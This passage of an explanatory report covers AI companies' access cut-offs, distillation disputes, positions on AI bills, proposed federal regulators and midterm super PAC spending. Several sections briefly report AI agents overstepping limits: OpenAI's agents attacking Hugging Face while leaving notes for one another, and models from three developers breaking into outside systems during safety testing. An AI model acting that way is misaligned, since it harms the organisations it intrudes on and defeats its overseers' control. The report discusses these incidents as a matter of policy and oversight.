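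In August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety testing. Allowing these uses while barring others is reasonable but can be hard in practice, because a benchmark that shows where Claude writes better code than GPT-5 also shows OpenAI what to improve.

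A year later OpenAI was the supplier ending access to its models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change in Anysphere's ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

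OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. As evidence, it said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that its next model, Astra, was so capable that the company had a greater responsibility to control how people used it.

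OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop supplying models to Cursor. Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI unit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Improvements to Cursor would now help a company whose owner was suing OpenAI.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers would still be able to use those models in Cursor with their own OpenAI access key or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". OpenAI later dropped its plan and on 2 December agreed to keep supplying the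 tool, which SpaceX now calls Grok Build, according to the 2026 article *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. On the day OpenAI announced the cut-off, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor and called the company a trusted partner, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. In 2025 Anthropic had restricted Windsurf merely because a rival might buy it. SpaceX was also a rival, and it had already bought Cursor. But Claude handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic depended on SpaceX for data-centre capacity, so it had much more to lose from a quarrel with SpaceX than from one with Windsurf.

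### Accusations of copying model outputs

The breach Musk admitted was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at a small fraction of the cost of developing them. Developers routinely distil their own models, but leading developers' terms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's terms contain a similar ban. Musk called the practice an industry standard, which may be true but is no defence to a breach of contract.

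American developers have used contracts to deal with copying by one another, but have taken their complaints about Chinese developers to the government. In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that this strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, because distillation on that scale requires such chips.

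Both companies would benefit if the government acted, since Chinese developers offer capable models at low prices. The accusations are also hard for outsiders to check, because only the supplier has records of who asked what. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, a normal number for a business customer or a large set of benchmark tests. The 13 million it attributed to MiniMax are much harder to explain innocently. In 2025, during peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek had said that it did not train its R1 model on examples copied from OpenAI, although the web pages it used might have contained text written by OpenAI's models.

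The threat also led competitors to cooperate. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. A user blocked by one company can easily open an account with a competitor, so all three gain from sharing warnings, and none had to give up customers it wanted to keep.

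### Telling a sound reason from a pretext

A supplier can have a good reason to cut off a customer and also profit from doing it. xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI had a real basis for distrusting SpaceX, even if it also hoped to take Cursor's customers. Proving a breach, or proving that the supplier benefited, therefore doesn't settle whether the supplier used the breach as an excuse.

A company's explanation for restricting a competitor is more credible if it treats non-competing customers who pose the same risk the same way. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if its records showed that it had cut off ordinary customers for distillation as quickly as it moved against SpaceX. Meta's rule fails this test badly, because it allowed a bank's or an airline's chatbot to send any number of messages but excluded a tiny start-up whose product was the chatbot.

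The remedy should also fit the danger. OpenAI was worried about how SpaceX would use its models, but it planned to let developers keep using them inside SpaceX's product with their own keys. That may have been a sensible compromise, since OpenAI could still block a misused key, but answers from its models would still have passed through software that SpaceX controlled. A supplier mainly concerned about copying would be expected to ask for audits, limits on storing outputs or a written promise not to train on them, and to end the contract only if the customer refused.

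The timing of access decisions can also help explain them. Anthropic restored Claude to Windsurf once OpenAI was no longer the buyer, although the product and its users were largely the same. This fits Kaplan's explanation and would have contradicted one based on safety.

The most useful evidence is what executives wrote to each other before they decided, and outsiders rarely have it. The Italian authority obtained OpenAI's planning document and Meta's correspondence with the chatbot makers because it had the power to ask for them. Nobody has used such a power on the decisions about Windsurf and Cursor, and an agency would have little reason to. More than 80% of Italians use WhatsApp, and rivals had no comparable way to reach them through another messaging app. Cursor, however, could replace a supplier that handled 5% of its traffic, so a cut-off like that may do very little harm to competition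 even if it is spiteful or dishonest.

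## Rival positions on AI laws

Unlike a supplier's decision to cut off a rival, a law affects every developer at once. It rarely costs them all the same amount, so AI companies argue about a bill's details as well as whether it should pass.

The states legislated first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, while Musk publicly supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener then wrote the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical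 safety incidents within 15 days, but it does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

### How the details decide who pays

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The change exempted companies with revenue between the two figures from most of the bill.

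Any such threshold makes compliance costs jump for a company that crosses it. If staff, paperwork and outside reviewers cost every covered developer $20 million a year, a company just above the line would spend 4% of its revenue on them. Anthropic, which took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would spend about 0.05%. As a share of revenue, the burden is heaviest on companies that have just grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

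Anthropic (2026) proposed a different threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published that June. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a well-funded newcomer that had sold almost nothing. This makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous without having any customers. But it would also bring a new competitor under the rules before it had earned any money to pay for compliance.

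Audits favour companies that already let outsiders test their models. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois took up the idea in SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature market of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If the few good evaluators are already busy with Anthropic and OpenAI, a developer that needs its first audit may have to wait or pay more.

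Liability affects rich companies more. A start-up with $20 million cannot pay a $1 billion judgment, so raising its potential liability beyond a certain point has no further effect on it, whereas Google would have to pay in full. A law that protected compliant companies from lawsuits would therefore benefit the largest of them most. Anthropic rejects any such protection in its framework. Fines can also affect companies unequally. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is too little to matter to any frontier developer. Anthropic would scale penalties with global annual revenue. Alphabet takes in several times as much as Anthropic, mostly from advertising, so the same violation could cost Google several times as much.

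Some rules are harder for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls, but Meta could not recall Llama weights that thousands of people had downloaded. A strict version of the rule could therefore stop companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models.

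Developers have also spent election money on preemption, which helps any company that sells nationwide because one set of rules replaces several. How much it helps depends on the accompanying federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined duties on large developers with a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explains that the draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI, but not how companies build it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would leave the country worse off.

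### What each company said about the bills

The table compares the companies' own letters and posts where they exist. Google, Meta and Microsoft have mostly let trade groups respond to state bills. A dash means that no clear statement on the law in the company's own name was readily found.

| Company | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
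| OpenAI | Lobbied against it in 2025; asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 | Says it supported it | Says it supported it | Wants mandatory national rules, with states acting until Congress does |
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it passed | Says it supported it | Says it supported it | Only with a strong federal law, and narrowly; its own draft bill overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
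| Google | — | — | — | Asked the White House in March 2025 to support it for frontier models |
| Meta | Called the signed law a positive step | — | — | Its lobbyists backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | Its lobbyists backed the same ban |

The ban in the last two rows passed the House in May 2025, but the Senate removed it. The Financial Times reported at the time that lobbyists for Google and Amazon were also pressing for it.

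Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic argued that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the law would put them all on an equal footing. It also said the bill would write into law what it and several rivals already did. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, and three others, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee noted that some of the groups might not have had time to respond to late changes.

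OpenAI took a different position in a letter to Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already committed itself to both, so the proposal would have required nothing new of it. Meta had refused to sign the EU code a month before the letter, so it would have had to make a safety agreement with a federal agency or comply with California's law in full. The letter also asked the state to exempt small developers, and SB 53's revenue threshold largely did so.

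OpenAI changed its position on California's AI law within a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Legislators had narrowed the law's definition of a critical incident in 2025. A break-in to a model's files, for example, counted only if it led to death or injury. An attack that injured nobody may not have qualified under any part of the definition, and OpenAI asked the state to close this gap after its own models had exposed it.

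In September, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, without mentioning that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. He was franker about four newer California bills, saying that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. His list also included independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI objected to that bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois, while Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI may have liked the idea of an audit but not this version, which is a common way for a company to support a law in public and weaken it in private.

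### The June 2026 order and the private rulebook

The federal government meanwhile relied on requests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. The order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in a version he had postponed in May, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Politico called the cut a victory for the industry. Thirty days is a short time to test a model for dangerous abilities that its developer may not have found, but every extra week delays sales and gives rivals time to catch up.

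The order told officials to work out the details, and on 4 August the White House presented a framework to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, through a process that may be classified. An accord at the White House followed in September.

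Smaller and open-source developers worried about the effect on the market. Nolan's sources understood that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a risk to national security, and that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The exemption for open-weight models spares their developers a review, but it could hurt them if banks and government departments started to prefer models that US officials had checked, because these developers might have no way to submit theirs. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

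Some critics of the arrangement normally disagree with each other. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where the public could question it. A company that already knows the rules can prepare its next model for the review while a competitor has to guess, and that advantage remains even if the rules are sensible.

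### Proposals for a federal regulator

Three chief executives published plans for something more permanent within about five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under American leadership, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They differed on who should have final authority. The table compares their plans with the main House bill and a draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn.

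| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | Who tests the models | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Federal Aviation Administration | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | The government, with safeguards against abuse |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody at first; the body could later control access to the market |
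| Altman, 2026 | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | The forum, by withholding access to frontier models and markets |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | None | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer | A federal judge, at the department's request |

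In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he now wanted more than the transparency laws Anthropic had backed in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Anthropic's Mythos model then showed that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that threatened national security. He proposed mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's framework was less definite about this power and gave legislators several options, including requiring the agency to go to court.

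Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his plan for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog on 14 July. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and he hoped to have the watchdog working by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026), and Altman and Musk praised it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

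An industry-funded body can hire experts faster and pay them better than a government department. But it depends on fees from the companies it judges, so it needs outside supervision. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has overseen American stock markets since the 1930s. No federal agency has comparable experience with AI. Altman's plan has a different weakness. A forum that controls access to frontier models would have the most power over countries without their own, and the least over China.

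The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan, reported that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, checked by government auditors. They also discussed a role for federal courts in blocking models and limits on state law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called these negotiations the most likely route to a law that year, though Trump suggested that he would not sign one. A headline carried by Newsquawk, a financial news service, cited Punchbowl's sources as saying that the senators had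 been close to a deal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The headline is weak evidence because it did not explain the disagreements and nothing else supports it.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal body could halt a model. The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous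 AI*).

Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill combined strong preemption with weak enforcement. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce anything. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", but Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for writing a bill at all. Bullock found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules, but better on evaluators' access to information. He also suggested that Anthropic may have had a good-faith reason for the weaker powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse stronger ones. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three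 weeks.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He promised to narrow the preemption clause and said the damage threshold came from California law. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack would not have reached that threshold. This is a good objection to using the threshold for shutdowns but is less persuasive for reporting, because Cimino said the draft would also require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

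The change between June and October is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. Those measures included an option for an agency to order a halt itself, which the draft leaves out. Cimino explained that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that doesn't limit either state or federal regulation. That may be true, but Anthropic is likely to end up with less if it opens with its compromise.

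### The capture charge at its strongest

In an October 2025 post on X, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Later events allow a fuller argument for the charge than Sacks made.

The rules a leading company proposes tend to be ones it already follows. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 formalised practices that responsible laboratories had adopted voluntarily, so the law cost it almost nothing. A newcomer would have to build the same teams, policies and review committees from scratch. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made this point about OpenAI's request to California, saying that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies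 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large companies could absorb such costs more easily than small ones.

Established companies also help to write the details. A handful of them saw the August framework, and a few congressional offices saw Anthropic's bill before Politico did. Warnings can also serve as advertising, since calling a product dangerously capable tells customers that it is capable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June essay would draw both accusations. Federal preemption would stop states from correcting a national rule that leading companies had shaped. Dickinson adds that early rules can lock in early designs, so a competitor with a safer but unfamiliar method might have to pass tests written for someone else's.

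This argument holds even if Amodei believes every word of his essay, because he could still propose the rules that his own staff found natural, having already written them for Anthropic. Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Economists usually explain such calls by saying that the leaders expect the rules to hurt someone else more.

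The charge that developers support AI laws to win customers from rivals is weak in the case of SB 53. The law's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it mainly binds Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A $1 million fine would not put any of them out of business, and a law that costs them so little would win almost no customers from them. The charge is much stronger against expensive rules, such as mandatory monitoring during training, which OpenAI says has already caused it "great cost and delays". Even with such rules, competition from Chinese open-weight models that they don't cover would limit the gain.

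After years of listening to companies, Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. That is one reporter's impression, and it doesn't answer critics who believe they are sincere but still make the charge. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but finds the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

Regulatory capture can also happen when companies avoid rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to make safety rules look unpatriotic. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a few months' extra speed would not secure a lasting lead. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom fits his description. In it, Lehane compared California's AI bills to rules that might have slowed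 the aerospace industry during the Space Race. Sacks's charge covers only companies that ask for rules, but a company that avoids a $1 billion safety programme also profits, as does one that imposes the programme on a rival.

### The tests of sincerity, for supporters and opponents

A developer's support for a proposal is more credible if the proposal would burden that developer. By this test, Anthropic's support for SB 53 earns little credit, except for the years when it followed the same practices voluntarily. The June framework would burden Anthropic more, because an agency is likely to block a frontier developer's model first. But it also included a duty to watch for distillation, with channels for warning the government and other developers, which would help Anthropic protect its main commercial asset. The October draft would burden Anthropic less than the June framework. OpenAI gave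 up little by asking California to require safeguards that its own failure had just forced it to adopt. Hassabis's voluntary review would have placed little burden on Google.

Companies save money by defeating a rule whatever reason they give, so the test of a stated reason is whether they would accept a rule changed to address it. Companies often said that state laws would crush start-ups. That objection lost most of its force when California raised its threshold to $500 million, yet two trade groups still opposed the bill outright. The proposed ten-year ban on state laws would have protected Google and Meta as fully as any start-up, so concern for small companies cannot explain why Google's and Meta's lobbyists wanted it.

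OpenAI has changed its position the most as its circumstances changed. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. New evidence could explain the last change, since the Hugging Face attack alarmed many people who had no stake in the company. Self-interest could also explain it, because OpenAI now had expensive safeguards, angry regulators and a reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs. If OpenAI keeps its new position when the attention fades, the explanation based on new evidence will look more plausible.

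Anthropic kept asking for regulation as it grew from a challenger into a company worth more than $1 trillion, which counts in its favour. About a month before its shares began trading, it became less protective of state law and more protective of developers against the government. Google's position is hard to read. It asked for preemption in 2025. Hassabis proposed a standards body in 2026, but he stepped down as chief executive in August and remained as chair, so his plan may not be Google's. Meta has mostly resisted rules, but its interest in resisting them stayed the same, so its record is not a good test of whether its position depends on its interests.

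In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing, so all three can be held to their own standards on containment. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore calling for duties they had recently failed to meet. The rules would have bound them too, so this wasn't hypocrisy, but neither can present itself as the careful company whose practices the law should copy.

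Some companies prefer voluntary commitments to laws. The three disclosures are evidence for their view, because SB 53 did not clearly require the disclosures, but the timing is evidence against it. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, and the public did not learn of the attack until July.

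## Election spending by rival camps

AI investors and executives also spent money to influence who will write the next laws. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, so it buys its own advertisements for or against them. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. The Public First network wants stricter rules and mostly opposes overriding state laws.

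### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (Fortune, 2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together gave the group $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The main committee took in about $76 million up to 14 October 2026, according to federal filings examined in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), so these donors supplied almost all of its money.

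The group claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) recorded $50.8 million for the whole year, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported. Pledges and gifts to an affiliated nonprofit may explain much of the difference. Announcing a large sum is useful in itself, because legislators who expect $125 million of attack ads may back down before the group buys any.

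Public First was a response to Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and Carson called the rival network "the forcing function" in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Anthropic (2026) gave Public First's central nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). OpenAI's president, by contrast, had funded Leading the Future.

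The table's spending totals and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
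| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit) |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Meta stayed out of both networks and concentrated on state elections, especially in states considering AI bills or a halt to new data centres. It committed $65 million to four super PACs, including $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a committee in California. The committees returned $25 million of this in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing a New York Times report. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and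 would not explain them. The California committee had spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

Google and Microsoft relied on ordinary corporate PACs, which collect limited donations from employees and may give directly to candidates. Anthropic set up its own, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Google and Microsoft would have benefited if Leading the Future had won a single set of national rules, so they had good reason to let Andreessen Horowitz pay for the campaign.

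### The crypto industry's method

Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a leading critic of the crypto industry. Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times.

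Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, rarely discussed cryptocurrency in its ads because few voters chose a candidate on that basis. Leading the Future copied the approach. In Texas it promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Manhattan it attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat, for having worked at Palantir, a software company that serves the federal immigration agency ICE. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.

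An advertisement about immigration can help elect or defeat a candidate, but it cannot persuade voters to want lighter AI rules. Other politicians get the message about AI because they know who paid for the ad and why. This method is hard to counter because voters may never learn that AI policy was at stake. The winner also gains no mandate on AI.

Crypto's critics had no wealthy companies behind them in 2024, but Leading the Future provoked an opponent with money from its own industry. Each side's spending then gave the other side's donors a reason to give more, and the contest came to resemble the auction that Salop and colleagues described.

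### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring and the Democratic primary would in effect decide the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target. It had spent $1.1 million against him when Public First's Democratic committee put its first $450,000 into the race in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

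Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million on this primary. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, splits this into about $13.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. Counts after the general election put support for Bores at about $15 million.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to 39.1% for another assembly member, Micah Lasher. The camp that wanted Bores in Congress had outspent the camp that didn't by at least $5 million, so the result doesn't simply show that money wins. It doesn't show that the attack ads were wasted either. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him, more than Leading the Future spent against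 Bores. Any of these advantages could account for the four-point gap.

Many observers told Sledge that the attacks had helped Bores. Without them, he would probably have had far less outside money, since Public First entered the race in response, and he could not have presented himself as the man the AI industry feared. But he may also have lost votes over the claim about ICE, and nobody has published evidence that separates the two effects.

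The defeat also changed little about the policy in dispute. Lasher, too, campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future itself endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

The group's spending may have been aimed mainly at other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog critical of the industry, thinks the group wanted to scare them out of regulating technology companies at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If this worked, the effect would be hard to measure because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced.

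The backlash is easier to see. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, a quarter of all it had raised by then (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Donors angry about the attacks had made the next campaign against a legislator more expensive.

### What the filings leave out

Leading the Future's main committee paid out $52 million up to mid-October but reported no election advertising of its own. In publicly reported transfers, it gave $47 million to other committees, which bought the ads. Libnanews warns that adding the transfers to the advertising spending counts the same money twice.

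Other payments are harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation in The Intercept. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, and there has been no ruling on the allegation.

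For Public First, the main gap concerns who gave the money. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can take part in politics without naming its donors to the FEC. Between April and June 2026 it sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, the committee that supported Bores. Through the committee's filings, that money can be traced only as far as the nonprofit. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million. The donors of most of the rest have not been publicly identified.

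Anthropic says that neither of its gifts may be used to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement didn't mention this condition, and that day's headline in Bloomberg Government was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Even if Public First Action keeps to the condition, the money can help candidates indirectly, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend its other donors' money on elections instead. Outsiders can't tell how much this happened, because Public First Action doesn't publish accounts that detailed.

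### How the candidates fared

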